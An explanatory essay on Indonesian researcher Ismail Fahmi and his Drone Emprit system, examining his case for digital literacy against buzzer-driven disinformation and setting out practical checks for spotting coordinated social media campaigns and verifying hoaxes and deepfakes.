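# Ismail Fahmi on AI and digital literacy as a defense against disinformation

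## Ismail Fahmi, Drone Emprit and the case for literacy

Ismail Fahmi is an Indonesian information scientist who studies how false stories and organized propaganda spread through social media. He founded Drone Emprit, a software system and research group that collects online news and social media posts and analyzes who is spreading which message. An emprit is a small finch-like bird, and the system does not involve aircraft. Fahmi argues that the public, especially students and journalists, must learn how online manipulation works because the people behind it deliberately stay hidden. He is a different person from Fahmi Fadzil, Malaysia's communications minister, who speaks on the same subject.

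### Career and company

Fahmi earned a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering from the Institute of Technology Bandung, then a master's and a doctorate in information science from the University of Groningen in the Netherlands, according to *Ismail Fahmi*, a speaker's biography from the French economics conference Les Rencontres Économiques. His research interests include digital libraries, plagiarism detection and natural language processing, the branch of computing that extracts information from ordinary text. He teaches at Universitas Islam Indonesia in Yogyakarta and worked with the university to set up Drone Emprit Academic, which gives students, researchers and journalists free access to social media data.

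Legowo (2023), in *Ketika Penyebaran Berita Palsu Melahirkan Industri Baru* ("When the spread of fake news gives birth to a new industry"), writes that Drone Emprit's software began in Amsterdam in 2009, under a company called Media Kernels Netherlands B.V., and was first used in Indonesia in 2012. Fahmi's Indonesian company, PT Media Kernels Indonesia, sells it as a monitoring service to ministries and businesses that want to know what people are writing about them.

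Fahmi began working on political disinformation around the 2014 presidential election, which Joko Widodo, known as Jokowi, won against Prabowo Subianto. OODA Loop's *In Indonesia, Fake News is Ubiquitous, So He Created a Software* (2019) credits him with an instrumental part in the crackdown on fake news that followed the vote. His reasons for taking up this work are less clear, though the election probably created demand for it. It required little technical change, since a program that shows a bank which accounts are complaining about it can also show which accounts are pushing a rumor about a candidate. By the end of 2019, according to OODA Loop, he was the first expert news outlets approached when an issue such as the unrest over racial discrimination in West Papua dominated social media.

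He has also held office in Muhammadiyah, one of Indonesia's largest Islamic organizations, which runs its own schools and universities. PWMU.CO (2023), a Muhammadiyah news site in East Java, identified him as vice chair of the central leadership's library and information council when he addressed about 400 of the site's contributors and agents that August. He had already spoken at Muhammadiyah events, including the 2021 seminar where he made the fullest of the statements discussed below.

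### What Drone Emprit reports

An episode from September 2019 shows the kind of result the system produces. Students were organizing protests under the hashtag #GejayanMemanggil ("Gejayan is calling", after a street in Yogyakarta). When a second hashtag, #TurunkanJokowi ("bring Jokowi down"), began to trend, people asked Fahmi who had made it.

According to Legowo, the system used each tweet's date, username, number of followers, retweets and likes, and profile picture. Fahmi compared the two hashtags over time and mapped which accounts were repeating which. He reported on September 24 that #TurunkanJokowi had taken off a day after the students' hashtag, that the accounts using it were outside the students' network, and that student accounts had neither written nor amplified it. He ended by warning that demands that were not the students' own might appear online or in speeches at the protest.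 The thread received between 18,000 and 20,000 retweets, and the national outlets Tempo and Detik cited it.

Legowo treats the hashtag as disinformation based on this analysis, which seems hasty. A call for a president to step down is a demand, so it cannot be true or false, though people could have been misled into thinking the students were making it. Much of Drone Emprit's output is similar evidence about who is speaking, which may not show whether what they say is accurate. Other researchers have used the system to study false claims. Insani's (2020) master's thesis at Gadjah Mada University, *Pemanfaatan Drone Emprit untuk Penguatan Ketahanan Siber dalam Pemetaan Hoaks*, examined its use for mapping Twitter hoaxes in the 2019 presidential campaign and classified such hoaxes as non-military threats to the state.

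### Hoaxes, disinformation and literacy

Indonesians call any false claim that circulates a hoax, or *hoaks*, whatever the intent behind it. The term had entered the national vocabulary by 2019, much as "fake news" had elsewhere, according to CompassList's *Prosa.ai and Indonesian ministry fight fake news with anti-hoax chatbot*. The communications ministry counted 12,547 hoax issues on websites and digital platforms between August 2018 and the end of 2023.

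Disinformation is a narrower term, and Legowo uses a standard definition of it as false or inaccurate information that someone spreads deliberately to mislead or deceive. The purpose may be to win support for a person or an idea, to turn people against one, or to stir up fear or anger. Misinformation is false content spread without that intent. The same fabricated story can be disinformation when a campaign worker posts it and misinformation when a retired teacher forwards it to her family, and the two people should be treated differently.

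Digital literacy is the ability to find, judge and share online information with an understanding of how platforms spread it. AI literacy adds knowledge of what AI systems can produce, how they fail and how to check their output, including deepfakes, which are images, voice recordings or videos that AI has made or altered so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. *Kecerdasan Artifisial dalam Arus Informasi dan Media* (2025), from the Alliance of Independent Journalists (AJI), argues that because AI can generate highly realistic text, images and video, academics have a duty to teach both kinds of literacy so that students and the wider public can tell valid information from misleading information. Fahmi's main statements on literacy date from 2019 to 2022, before chatbots and image generators came into everyday use, and they concern organized accounts and hoaxes. He took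 up AI in a talk in March 2023.

### The argument

Fahmi made the relevant remarks on separate occasions and did not join them into one argument himself. In order, they are roughly as follows.

1. Manipulating opinion online has become an occupation. At the Muhammadiyah seminar of September 30, 2021, which Rahmawati (2021), in *Drone Emprit Founder Dissects Problems Surrounding 'Buzzers'*, reported, Fahmi said that the work of buzzers (people or accounts, often paid, that amplify a message) had turned into a profession. He described them as "cyber troops" under the control of governments, militaries, political parties and major industries, with much of the labor automated.
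2. The harm goes beyond mistaken opinions. At the same seminar he listed trolling, smear campaigns against opponents and the deliberate polarization of online debate.
3. The operators conceal themselves. Buzzers in Indonesia, he said there, "hide behind names and hide behind a pattern."
4. Sincere people can end up carrying someone else's message. This was the point of his warning to students in September 2019. He repeated it on April 9, 2022, when #TurunkanJokowi returned ahead of another student protest and he attributed its rise to people riding on the demonstration.
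5. Fame and office are no guide to reliability. In 2021 he named the two most influential spreaders of health misinformation in the country, according to a Rest of World article excerpted in the Social Science Research Council's *"Fake news" laws are failing to stem Covid-19 misinformation in Southeast Asia*. One was the celebrity Jerinx, who told his followers that a global elite had exaggerated the pandemic. The other was a former health minister.

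At the 2021 seminar, Fahmi argued that researchers should do more to expose these operations and that the public should learn the strategies buzzers use. "We should tell them which news are hoaxes and such," he said, and he wanted people to know when particular buzzers were attacking them. His conference biography summarizes this aim as "data-driven literacy for the public."

### Does the conclusion follow?

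That conclusion holds only in part, because it contains two remedies. One is to teach people how manipulation works, which gives them a skill. The other is to tell them what is false and who is behind it, which they must take on trust.

The premise about concealment favors the verdict. If a campaign shows only as a pattern across thousands of accounts, a person reading a single post cannot see it, however carefully she reads. She needs somebody with the data to map it. Many of Fahmi's followers seem to have reached the same view. Legowo found Twitter users tagging him to ask that he run a suspicious episode through Drone Emprit. Legowo reads these requests as a sign of trust, but they are also a sign that the users would rather he did the judging.

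A defender of Fahmi can reply that people learn from the example of his verdicts. Someone who followed the 2019 thread saw that it is possible to ask when a hashtag took off and which accounts pushed it, and may ask the same questions next time. By June 2022 Fahmi had posted 305 slide presentations online, free to download, which provide many worked examples. This argument has some force, but the lesson people draw may be cruder than the analysis. One grateful reply to the 2019 thread said, in effect, that every crowd has infiltrators, and a reader who learns only that will find it easy to dismiss an entirely genuine protest.

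People also do not always act on what they know. Among the earlier research that Legowo reviews, one study found that people pass on false news mainly to keep their own group connected and up to date, with little malice. Another found that readers focus on headlines that fit their politics and read no further when a headline does not. Neither habit comes from a lack of information, so more information may not change it. The same review includes work that calls ordinary users the most effective front line against digital deception, which gives some support to the case for training them. But that case assumes that training changes what people share, an empirical claim that Fahmi's premises do not establish.

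If manipulation is a profession, as the first premise holds, then somebody is paying for it. Harry Sufehmi, who founded the Indonesian anti-hoax group Mafindo, drew that inference in comments to Nieman Lab in 2023 and proposed a remedy that Fahmi did not stress. He said that most people who spread hoaxes are victims, and that the authorities should educate them and save prosecution for the organizers and above all the sponsors. He also faulted platforms for promoting content because it is engaging. Mafindo shares Fahmi's emphasis on citizens and doubts that government can fix the problem from the top down, so the disagreement is over how much weight to give each remedy.

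In Rahmawati's report of the seminar, Fahmi asked less of the state and the platforms. He called for research and public education but made no specific demands of any ministry or technology company. He may have been wary of asking a government to police cyber troops because he counts governments among those who control them.

Events in 2026 make the omission look more serious. In July the deputy communications minister, Nezar Patria, also recommended digital literacy, calling it a fortress against disinformation, according to Liputan6's *Marak Disinformasi di Medsos, Masyarakat Dituntut Kritis Terima Informasi* (2026). Republika's *Google Ungkap Operasi Buzzer Pro-Pemerintah RI yang Terbesar di Dunia* (2026) found from Google's notices that the company removed more than 19,000 YouTube channels in influence operations linked to Indonesia between July and September. Most of the networks promoted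 the government. One network of 10,134 channels, which Google closed in August, praised the government and attacked its critics. This does not prove that the government paid for the praise. Still, viewers could not have taken those channels down by reading more carefully, while Google, which hosted them, could remove them all at once.

### Clients and credibility

If the public has to take verdicts on trust, it matters who issues them. Media Kernels had more than 70 clients at the time of Legowo's study, and it marketed its products to government, business, non-profit groups and educational institutions. Fahmi could therefore publish an analysis of a campaign that helped or hurt a paying customer. The magazine Rest of World raised this issue in a 2021 profile and sided with him. *How one coder became Indonesia's misinformation guru* (Werdmuller, 2021) quotes the magazine's finding that most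 observers think he manages the interests of bodies that might be "either his clients or his targets." That finding describes his reputation, and it would take an audit of his work to show whether he has earned it.

Some Twitter users were harsher. In December 2021 one of them asked where Drone Emprit got its data, suggested that Fahmi fed in whatever he liked, and said that anyone could buy the product. Fahmi replied with a link to a recorded talk explaining the system's concept and technology. In April 2022 another user told him that, to be fair, he should also investigate who was behind the campaigns to postpone the election or give Jokowi a third term. Legowo found that the responses to that thread were more critical of Fahmi than supportive, whereas many in 2019 had been supportive. The study covers one account on one platform and a few selected tweets, so it shows that the complaint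 exists but provides little evidence of how widely people share it.

Fahmi's reply addresses only one of the two complaints. A talk about the technology and his practice of posting his slides address the charge that he invents his results, but not the question of which subjects he picks. His motto for the system is "We don't claim to be neutral, but we insist on being truthful", and an analyst can keep that promise in every thread he publishes while never looking into the campaign that would embarrass a client. Nothing in Legowo's study suggests that Fahmi has done so. His client base was not secret, since Legowo's references include a page of clients from Media Kernels. To settle the matter, he would also have to disclose which analyses a client had commissioned and how he chooses the ones he does for the public.

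## How to recognize a coordinated campaign

In a coordinated campaign, many accounts act together to make a message look more widely held than it is. The cyber troops that Fahmi described at the September 2021 seminar use "computational propaganda" to manipulate opinion on Twitter, Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. The term covers bots (accounts run wholly or partly by software), algorithms and other automation. According to Rahmawati, he said these groups are structured, with influencers, buzzers and teams of fans who amplify the message.

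Before the 2019 presidential election, Fahmi explained in VICE's *'This Is Pure Business. It Has Nothing to Do With Personal Politics'* that a handful of bots with as few as ten followers each can start a hashtag, and that influencers with thousands of followers then make it trend.

Bots are only part of a coordinated campaign, however. In late 2021, Fahmi, Sastramidjaja, Berenschot and colleagues reported in *The threat of cyber troops* that Indonesian propaganda depends on informal, shifting networks of paid people, with little use of click farms or large marketing companies. Their overview drew on research that included interviews with 78 buzzers and influencers. A photograph in Wijayanto and Berenschot's *Organisation and funding of social media propaganda* shows one buzzer's desk with seven mobile phones and dozens of phone cards. Someone at that desk can run dozens of accounts by hand,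 and a search for bots would miss all of them. Checking whether accounts are acting together is therefore more useful than checking whether a human is typing.

### The checks, in order

Readers can draw a checklist from the methods of Drone Emprit and other investigators, though Rahmawati's report does not mention Fahmi offering one at the seminar.

A first step is to compare the number of posts with the number of accounts behind them. On a phone, a thousand posts from 40 accounts look much the same as a thousand from 900. A reader can sort a hashtag by newest posts and tally the account names in the first hundred. This gives only a rough idea, because the platform controls which posts a search returns. A full count requires software that collects the posts systematically.

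Readers can next check how old the accounts are and how they post. In 2018, bots used the hashtag #SkandalSandiaga to attack Sandiaga Uno, a vice-presidential candidate. Drone Emprit found that the bots had no followers, had all appeared that September, and used random names and pictures of beautiful women. Anyone can see most of this on a profile page, and can scroll down to see whether an account posts at all hours or on a single subject. Comparing when thousands of accounts post requires a tool. DFRLab's *#BotSpot* (2017) judged many bots easy to spot by eye, but a careful operator can defeat this check. A campaign coordinator told VICE that his team starts long before the election season and gives each fake account a personality, so that politicians and influencers believe it is real.

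Repeated wording is often the clearest sign, and readers can check for it by searching for a distinctive phrase in quotation marks. They can also use a reverse image search to find other copies of a picture. For videos, TikTok and Instagram have a page for each original soundtrack that lists the other accounts using it. Researchers used these pages for Amnesty International's *Building up Imaginary Enemies* (2026), a study of online attacks on critics of the Indonesian government. They also compared posting times, which X shows on every post. On other platforms, they had to extract the times from metadata.

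Identical images can reveal a coordinated campaign even when its text varies. Amnesty International's *Indonesia*, the press release for the study, describes anonymous X accounts that attacked the news magazine Tempo within an hour on May 17, 2025. The accounts used slightly different captions but the same graphic of the financier George Soros looming over Tempo's office. Language models can now reword a message for every account at almost no cost, so varied captions are weak evidence that posts are independent.

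The fourth check is social network analysis, which maps accounts as points and their reposts or replies as lines between them. Accounts that mostly repeat one another form a dense cluster, and the map shows whether a message spread beyond it. In August 2025, as Indonesians discussed raising a pirate flag from the Japanese comic *One Piece* ahead of Independence Day, a hashtag calling for the replacement of President Prabowo and Vice President Gibran appeared in the discussion. Drone Emprit found that the hashtag circulated only within certain clusters, as Nugroho (2025) reported in *Drone Emprit detects #SaatnyaGantiPrabowoGibran hashtag in One Piece flag discourse*. A reader can open the repost lists of a few popular posts and look for recurring names. A larger analysis requires a tool such as Drone Emprit Academic or a map someone else has published.

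It is worth asking who gains only after the other checks. Anyone can ask this without help, but it is the easiest check to misuse. Posts that praise a minister might come from his staff, an admirer, or an opponent who wants him to look as though he buys praise, so the answer suggests where to look for further evidence but is not evidence itself.

### An invented example

In this invented example, six accounts post about a new toll road. Five use one or both of two slogans, while the sixth, Eko, posts once in his own words.

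| Account | First slogan | Second slogan |
|---|---|---|
| Ayu | 09:00:00 | 13:00:00 |
| Budi | 09:00:20 | 13:00:15 |
| Citra | 09:00:50 | 13:00:40 |
| Dewi | 09:14:00 | none |
| Eko | none | none |
| Fitri | none | 13:00:55 |

Six accounts wrote nine posts, and Ayu, Budi and Citra wrote six of them. Two accounts are linked each time they post the same text within 60 seconds of each other. The first slogan links Ayu, Budi and Citra to one another. The second links them again and also links Fitri to all three. Dewi posted the first slogan about 15 minutes after the others, so she has no links, and neither does Eko.

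One match could be chance, since Fitri may have copied a slogan she had just seen. If the analyst requires two matches, only Ayu, Budi and Citra remain. If she accepts one match and extends the interval to 15 minutes, Dewi and Fitri join them, and the "campaign" grows from three accounts to five even though no one has posted anything new. A published network map should therefore include the settings used to make it, such as the number of matches required and the time interval.

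The map also looks the same whether one buzzer runs the Ayu, Budi and Citra accounts from three phones or three neighbors run them and have agreed to post at nine and at one.

### The 110 million claim

In March 2022 Luhut Binsar Pandjaitan, then coordinating minister for maritime affairs and investment, said that big data showed 110 million people on social media supporting a postponement of the 2024 election. Postponing it would have kept President Jokowi in office longer. A reader can first check such a number without software, by comparing it with the population. Indonesia had roughly 275 million people, so 110 million would have been two in five, including children.

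Fahmi answered on Twitter on March 12 that the figure was impossible. CNN Indonesia's *Analysts debunk claim 110 million people support election postponement* (2022) sets out his reasoning. Only 10,852 Twitter accounts had taken part, directly or indirectly, in discussing a third term for the president, and most opposed it. He rounded this to 10,000, about 0.055 percent of the country's 18 million Twitter users. He applied the same share to Indonesia's 140 million Facebook users and got 77,000 people, but he expected the real number to be lower because Twitter users were the most argumentative about politics. He concluded that someone would have had to inflate the data a thousand times or more to reach 110 million, which is about 1,400 times his Facebook estimate.

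This is a good argument against the claim that the 110 million came from what people wrote online. It is much weaker evidence of what Indonesians wanted. Fahmi counted accounts discussing a third term, a different proposal from a postponement, and people can support either without posting about it.

Opinion polls fill that gap, because they also reach people who never post. CNN Indonesia counted at least four polling organizations that had found majorities against postponing the election or extending the president's term. That month, the pollster SMRC found that about 10 percent of respondents wanted to delay the vote until 2027. More than 85 percent of social media users wanted it held in February 2024 as planned, according to Djawanews' *Telak survei SMRC permalukan Luhut ungkap hanya 10 persen rakyat ingin pemilu*.

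Luhut did not produce his data. On March 15 he insisted that they existed but asked "what's the point in revealing it", as Safitri (2022) reported in *Minister Luhut won't reveal big data supporting election postponement to public*. On April 11 a cybersecurity expert, Pratama Persadha, was still asking for the source, according to VOI's *110 Million Netizens Claimed To Agree On Postponed Election*. A count that outsiders cannot inspect deserves little weight, and that applies to Fahmi's too. The origin of his 10,852 is slightly unclear, because CNN Indonesia's article cites Lab45, a research institute, while the tweet that VOI quotes credits Drone Emprit.

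### Conversations are not people

Readers could make a similar mistake with Drone Emprit's own figures. In October 2026 the Constitutional Court declared inadmissible a lawsuit over the election of Vice President Gibran Rakabuming Raka. Fadhliansyah (2026), in *Drone Emprit Ungkap Respons Publik Usai Putusan MK Soal Gibran*, reported that Drone Emprit had recorded 93,411 mentions of the case on six social media platforms and online news sites between September 10 and October 6. Drone Emprit classed 51.1 percent of the conversation as positive toward the lawsuit, 25.8 percent as neutral and 23.1 percent as negative.

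This figure is based on mentions, so it does not show that half of Indonesians back the lawsuit. One account can produce hundreds of mentions, and each news article also counts as one. The report also gives 355.68 million "engagements", which are reactions such as likes, shares and comments. That is more than the population of Indonesia, so it cannot be a count of people.

The percentages also depend on where Drone Emprit looked. On X, 65 percent of the conversation favored the lawsuit, while Instagram was more evenly divided. If X had supplied a larger share of the material, the overall figure would have been higher without anyone changing their mind. Pollsters try to prevent this by choosing respondents who represent the population, but a social media count includes whoever chose to post. The reported 800-fold growth in conversation is also less dramatic than it sounds, because it starts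 from only 113 mentions before the plaintiffs filed their case.

Readers also need to know what a sentiment figure refers to. In November 2026 Drone Emprit analyzed 347,234 posts and news items about the alleged wiretapping of President Prabowo. Much of the discussion concerned whether the police could investigate their own former chief independently. Ariesta's (2026) *Sentimen Negatif Kasus Penyadapan Prabowo Capai 33,5 Persen* gives negative sentiment as 33.5 percent in its headline, which a hurried reader could take as hostility to the president. The figure also combines news coverage, which was 89.9 percent neutral, with social media, where negative posts outnumbered positive ones by more than two to one.

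These reports can still show when attention rose and what triggered it. On X, discussion of the Gibran case peaked three days before the ruling, partly because of a clip of a judge questioning an official about education documents.

### Real supporters taken for bots

Genuine supporters can produce every pattern in the checklist. In the 2019 race, the head of Prabowo's digital volunteer team told VICE that the team had 12,000 volunteers and thousands of WhatsApp groups. One message to those groups could lead hundreds of people to post the same words within minutes, and they might all be sincere. Balairung Press' *The political buzzers drone in the Gejayan Memanggil strike* (2019) quotes the analyst Nyarwi as saying that protesting students could be called "voluntary" buzzers because they spoke knowingly and without pay.

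Guides for investigators are cautious for this reason. First Draft's *How to spot a bot (or not)* says its indicators might suggest automation but do not prove it, and GIJN's *How to Identify Bots, Trolls, and Botnets* warns that people often mislabel malicious accounts. Insani was more confident, concluding that Drone Emprit could separate "voice" from "noise" in the 2019 campaign. Separating them is hard when both come from the same event. According to the Lowy Institute's *How buzzer politics reshaping Indonesia's democracy*, real grassroots organizing and professional message management overlapped so much in the August 2025 protests that they became difficult to tell apart.

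Fahmi's analysis of those protests illustrates the risk of assuming a plot too quickly. Drone Emprit's data showed that the idea of dissolving parliament had been circulating well before demonstrators gathered there on August 25 to demand it. Someone who first heard the slogan that day might have thought a campaign had just invented it. Fahmi said the idea tends to return whenever there is bad news about parliament, as Nugroho (2025) reported in *'Drone Emprit' links negative coverage of parliament to DPR dismissal narrative*.

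### Coordination without a known sponsor

Investigators can be right that accounts acted together and still not know who organized or paid for the campaign. Amnesty's strongest case concerns a video that portrayed three activists as foreign agents after they protested against a military law in March 2025. The earliest copy Amnesty found on Instagram came from an account affiliated with Gerindra, the president's party. Between March 17 and 19, at least 31 accounts that appeared to belong to 27 military units posted the video, many with identical hashtags. At least 135 public Instagram accounts, most of them anonymous, also posted it between March 16 and 19.

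The 31 accounts had no verification badges, but they displayed official insignia and unit names and had long histories of posting about those units. Amnesty asked the government whether they were official and received no reply. A military link is therefore likely but not proven. Amnesty states that its indicators of coordination cannot establish a chain of command or definitively identify who is behind a network. It argues that the state is at fault even if the accounts were impostors, because the authorities let them pose as the military. In March 2026 an attacker threw acid at one of the three activists, Andrie Yunus. Investigators arrested four military intelligence officers over the attack, but the arrests do not establish who ordered the posts.

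Amnesty infers that accounts intended to deceive if they spread a falsehood in a coordinated way. This step in its method seems weaker, because people who sincerely believe a false story can also agree to post it together. The inference is therefore safer for an apparent army unit than for an anonymous account that joined in.

Platform data can help expose a coordinated campaign but do not always show who is behind it. The Lowy Institute's *Foreign interference and Indonesia's buzzer networks* concludes that new data from X reveal the networks amplifying false narratives but leave attribution "frustratingly elusive." ASPI's *Who sent thousands of tweets targeting Islamic extremism in Indonesia?* (2022), which used data Twitter shared with the Australian institute, also cautions that high-confidence attribution is not always possible.

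This uncertainty tends to disappear as a finding spreads. In 2026 Drone Emprit and four Indonesian newsrooms published a joint investigation of claims that Western organizations were behind the 2025 protests. They found hundreds of posts and articles, nearly half in foreign languages, and The Jakarta Post (2026) reported that pro-Russia and pro-China actors "might have been involved." *Who are the real foreign agents* (2026), in the same newspaper, stated that such actors had "actively amplified" the story. A post's language is some evidence of where it came from, but it does not show whom the writer works for. Asking who gains would not settle the matter either, since the investigation was part of a media program backed by the European Union, and a skeptic could ask who gains from the investigation too.

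The best leads on sponsors have come from interviewing the people who carry out the campaigns. After mapping several campaigns with Drone Emprit's software, Sastramidjaja and colleagues traced and interviewed buzzers and influencers. Coordinators indicated that the money came from senior politicians, cabinet ministers or people around them, and wealthy businessmen. A map of reposts cannot show who funded a campaign, but testimony from people who are paid to mislead still needs support from payment records or other documents.

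## How to check a hoax or AI-made content

A coordinated campaign can push a genuine clip as easily as a fake one, so readers also need to check the content itself. Fahmi has spoken about AI and deception several times since early 2023, mainly about who uses the technology and who should control it. He has said much less about how a viewer should examine a suspicious video.

### What Fahmi has said about AI

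His early remarks concerned religion. *Dakwah di Era Artificial Intelligence* (Marwantika, 2023) cites a Republika report of February 20, 2023, in which he urged Muhammadiyah to use and develop AI for preaching because many Islamic boarding school students and religious teachers were already asking ChatGPT about Islam. He discussed AI and religious authority in a talk on digital preaching on March 27.

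Muhammadiyah's website later gave users more direct advice, in the organization's words and not Fahmi's. An October 2023 article, quoted in Adeni's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) as a Source of Islamic Information*, told readers to make AI a tutor and not a "jockey", Indonesian slang for someone paid to do another person's schoolwork. Nahdlatul Ulama, another large Islamic organization, ruled that year that Muslims may ask AI about religion but must not base their practice on its answers, partly because chatbots make things up. This is a good rule for most subjects, since it treats a chatbot's answer as something to look into further.

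Fahmi discussed AI in elections at a July 21, 2023, webinar held by the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute, a research center in Singapore. He said that AI systems depend on the data people put into them, and that people could use biased data to shape opinion about presidential candidates (ISEAS, 2023). Candidates could use AI legitimately to produce campaign material, but he warned that the same tools could make fake images and that chatbots could produce fake dialogues to give a false impression of engagement. He added that people with little understanding of AI might flood the campaign with low-quality content.

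Fahmi proposed a global body and a national body to regulate AI. This was a notable change from the 2021 seminar on buzzers, where he had made no specific demands of the state. The webinar's call for voter education came from the other speaker, Khoirunnisa Nur Agustyati of the election group Perludem, who also wanted to warn voters about false stories before they spread.

At another ISEAS webinar on April 24, 2024, Fahmi described a failure in his own use of AI to analyze reactions to *Dirty Vote*, a documentary released during that year's election. The AI could not distinguish posts attacking the film from posts attacking the findings it presented (ISEAS, 2024), so he added human analysis. He also said that rules for social media campaigns should not infringe freedom of speech. That limit would also apply to rules on AI in campaigns, but he did not explain how a regulator could respect it.

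### Six checks, in order

None of those remarks explains how to check a clip. Most of the steps below come from fact-checkers, a lecturer and government officials, and only the second step resembles something Fahmi does himself.

1. **Stop before sharing.** Endang Wahyu Pamungkas, an informatics lecturer, advised people not to let emotion decide how they receive new information, in an interview with Universitas Muhammadiyah Surakarta (2023). He added that anyone who shares a false story is also responsible for the people it influences. He works at a Muhammadiyah university, but he was speaking for himself.

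2. **Find the first source.** Readers should look for the earliest post and ask how its author could have obtained the recording. Fahmi asks much the same about hashtags when he traces when they took off and which accounts pushed them. This is harder on WhatsApp, where a forwarded video may arrive with no sign of who made it. A deepfake of Yogyakarta's governor circulated there as part of a scam until the local government confirmed that it was fake, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Video of Yogyakarta Governor Used in Scam* (2026).

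3. **Search for the original.** A reader can take a still from the video and run a reverse image search. Fact-checkers at the newspaper Kompas did this with a video in which the minister Yusril Ihza Mahendra supposedly said that police had framed the actor Ammar Zoni in a drug case. As PPID Sukoharjo's *28 Desember 2025 Isu Hoaks Harian* (2025) recounts, the search led to a television channel's YouTube upload from that September. In it, Yusril was discussing a bill on seizing assets and did not mention the case.

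4. **Compare independent reports.** The Kompas team then searched for credible reports of the allegation and found none. That is strong evidence about a public speech by a minister, which reporters would have covered, but weak evidence about a private conversation. Ten websites that copy one post count as one source.

5. **Look for provenance data.** These are records attached to a file that show which device or program made it and how people edited it. A valid record helps, but a missing one means little, because a screenshot does not carry the record over and many apps remove it. In September 2025 the deputy communications minister, Nezar Patria, suggested that platforms offer users a way to check doubtful content as part of their standard service, according to VOI's *Deepfake Rises 550 Percent, Komdigi Asks Platforms To Present AI Content Recognition*.

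6. **Use a detection tool.** Kompas did so in June 2026 with a video of the businessman Haji Isam offering people 210 million rupiah in aid. Direktorat Pengendalian Ruang Digital's *26 Juni 2026 Isu Hoaks Harian* (2026) gives the result: the detector Hive Moderation put the probability that AI had generated his voice at 99.3 percent. Kompas had also found no valid information to support the offer.

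### The president who seemed to speak Mandarin

In late 2023, a few months before the presidential election, a video circulated that appeared to show President Joko Widodo giving a speech in Mandarin. Many people recognized it as a hoax, but many others believed it, according to Universitas Muhammadiyah Surakarta. The video makes a good exercise because viewers could have checked whether it was real without special software.

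The first step is not to forward the clip just because it is surprising. The next is to look for the earliest upload. A viewer who can't find it can still check the footage itself, which contains better clues than the account that posted it.

A search for the original leads to a speech from October 26, 2015. The president gave it at a gala hosted by three American organizations, including the US Chamber of Commerce, and a recording of him speaking in English went up on YouTube that year. The viewer can play the two versions side by side and compare his clothes, the stage and his gestures. If these match and only the speech differs, one version must be altered from the other. The upload date shows that the English version came first, since it had already been online for eight years.

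Other evidence supports this conclusion. English is the natural language for an American business audience, and a speech to them in Mandarin would have made news in 2015. Indonesian officials also confirmed that someone had manipulated the video, according to OECD's *Deepfake AI Video of President Jokowi Causes Public Misinformation in Indonesia* (2023). Their statement is weaker evidence than the recording, because a government has an interest in protecting its president and doubters can watch the recording themselves.

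Provenance data would not have helped, because the 2015 upload is older than the standards now in use. A detector could only have given a probability, and the conclusion was already close to certain.

The original does not show who altered the video or why. According to Endang, the AI used data from Mandarin speakers and fitted it to the president's facial expressions. That makes the video a deepfake, and it became a hoax once people shared it as real. Whether it was also disinformation depends on its maker's intent, since someone demonstrating dubbing software could have made the same clip.

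The same method would work on some other deepfakes that Muhtadi and Wihardja (2024) list from that campaign, such as a video of Prabowo Subianto speaking Arabic. It would work much less well on another of their examples, an audio recording in which party chairman Surya Paloh seemed to reprimand the candidate Anies Baswedan. A listener cannot run an image search on a voice, and journalists would not have been at a private scolding. She would have to rely on the people said to have been there, whoever released the recording, and a detector.

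### Why visible flaws are a weak test

People used to look for distorted hands, odd blinking, or lips that did not match the words. Such a flaw is still a reason to look further, though a poor connection or heavy compression can also put the lips out of time in a genuine video. The absence of flaws is now very weak evidence that a video is genuine. The National's *Dubai Police says deepfakes getting harder to detect* (2026) reports on a police study from October that stressed the need to verify where digital content came from and whether anyone had altered it. Nugraha's *Deputy Minister of Communication and Digital Affairs Cautions Deepfake Digital Fraud* (2026) reports that Nezar Patria had likewise warned in June that deepfakes closely resemble real people and are difficult to tell from genuine material.

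The improvement comes partly from how some of these systems learn. Endang named the generative adversarial network, which trains two programs against each other. One makes images, and the other tries to tell them from real ones. Whenever the second program succeeds, the first adjusts, so training removes the flaws that give a fake away. Many newer generators work differently, but their developers also have good reason to fix the flaws viewers have learned to notice.

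An imperfect fake can still reach a large audience. The Jakarta Post's *Victims swindled by scams using President Prabowo deepfakes* (2025) describes an account with more than 77,000 followers whose fabricated video of the president handing out financial aid reached 7.5 million views. Some viewers may have recognized it as fake, so the view count doesn't show how many people believed it.

Caution is needed with figures on how many Indonesians believe such videos. *AI-based disinformation and hate speech amplification* (2025), a review in the journal Frontiers in Communication, puts trust in deepfake content at 67 percent in regions with low digital literacy and 42 percent in regions with high digital literacy. It takes both figures from an earlier paper and does not explain how trust was measured. The figures also do not show how well people detect fakes, because a person who distrusts every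 video would score well without being able to tell real ones from fakes.

Background knowledge often helps viewers spot a fake more than sharp eyes do. In January 2024, a video went viral in which former president Suharto, who died in 2008, endorsed his old party, Golkar. The Conversation's *Deepfakes and disinformation swirl ahead of Indonesian election* (2024) describes it as fairly easy to debunk.

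### What a detector's score means

Detection software also has trouble keeping up with better fakes. Endang said that creators can edit a video precisely enough to get past a detector. OpenAI withdrew its own text detector in July 2023 because of its low accuracy, so the university's article was already too optimistic when it described ChatGPT's text as easy to detect with specialized software. The Frontiers review concludes that checking tools often lag behind the technology that produces disinformation. It adds that automated fact-checking is already difficult in one language and far harder in a country with more than 700 regional languages.

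The 99.3 percent for Haji Isam's voice is the tool's estimate for one clip, not its overall accuracy. To know how far to trust a detector, a user needs to know how often it misses fakes, how often it wrongly flags genuine clips, and roughly how common fakes are among the clips being tested.

The main reason to use a detector last is that its flags are more reliable when the other checks have left it a more suspicious set of clips. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector catches 90 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 10 percent of genuine clips. If someone runs it on 1,000 clips from her feed, of which 100 are fake, it flags 90 of the fakes and 90 of the 900 genuine clips, so a flag is right only half the time. If she first uses the other checks to set aside clips with a known origin, and half of the next 1,000 she tests are fake, the same detector flags 450 fakes and 50 genuine clips,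 so a flag is right 90 percent of the time.

### Genuine recordings dismissed as fake

The 90 genuine clips in the first test point to the opposite error, which is rejecting a real recording. People may do this once they know that AI can fake anything, and someone caught on tape can encourage them to. In *Deepfake dan Disinformasi*, A'yun, Putri and Putri discuss this as the "liar's dividend", the benefit a liar gets from being able to call true evidence a deepfake.

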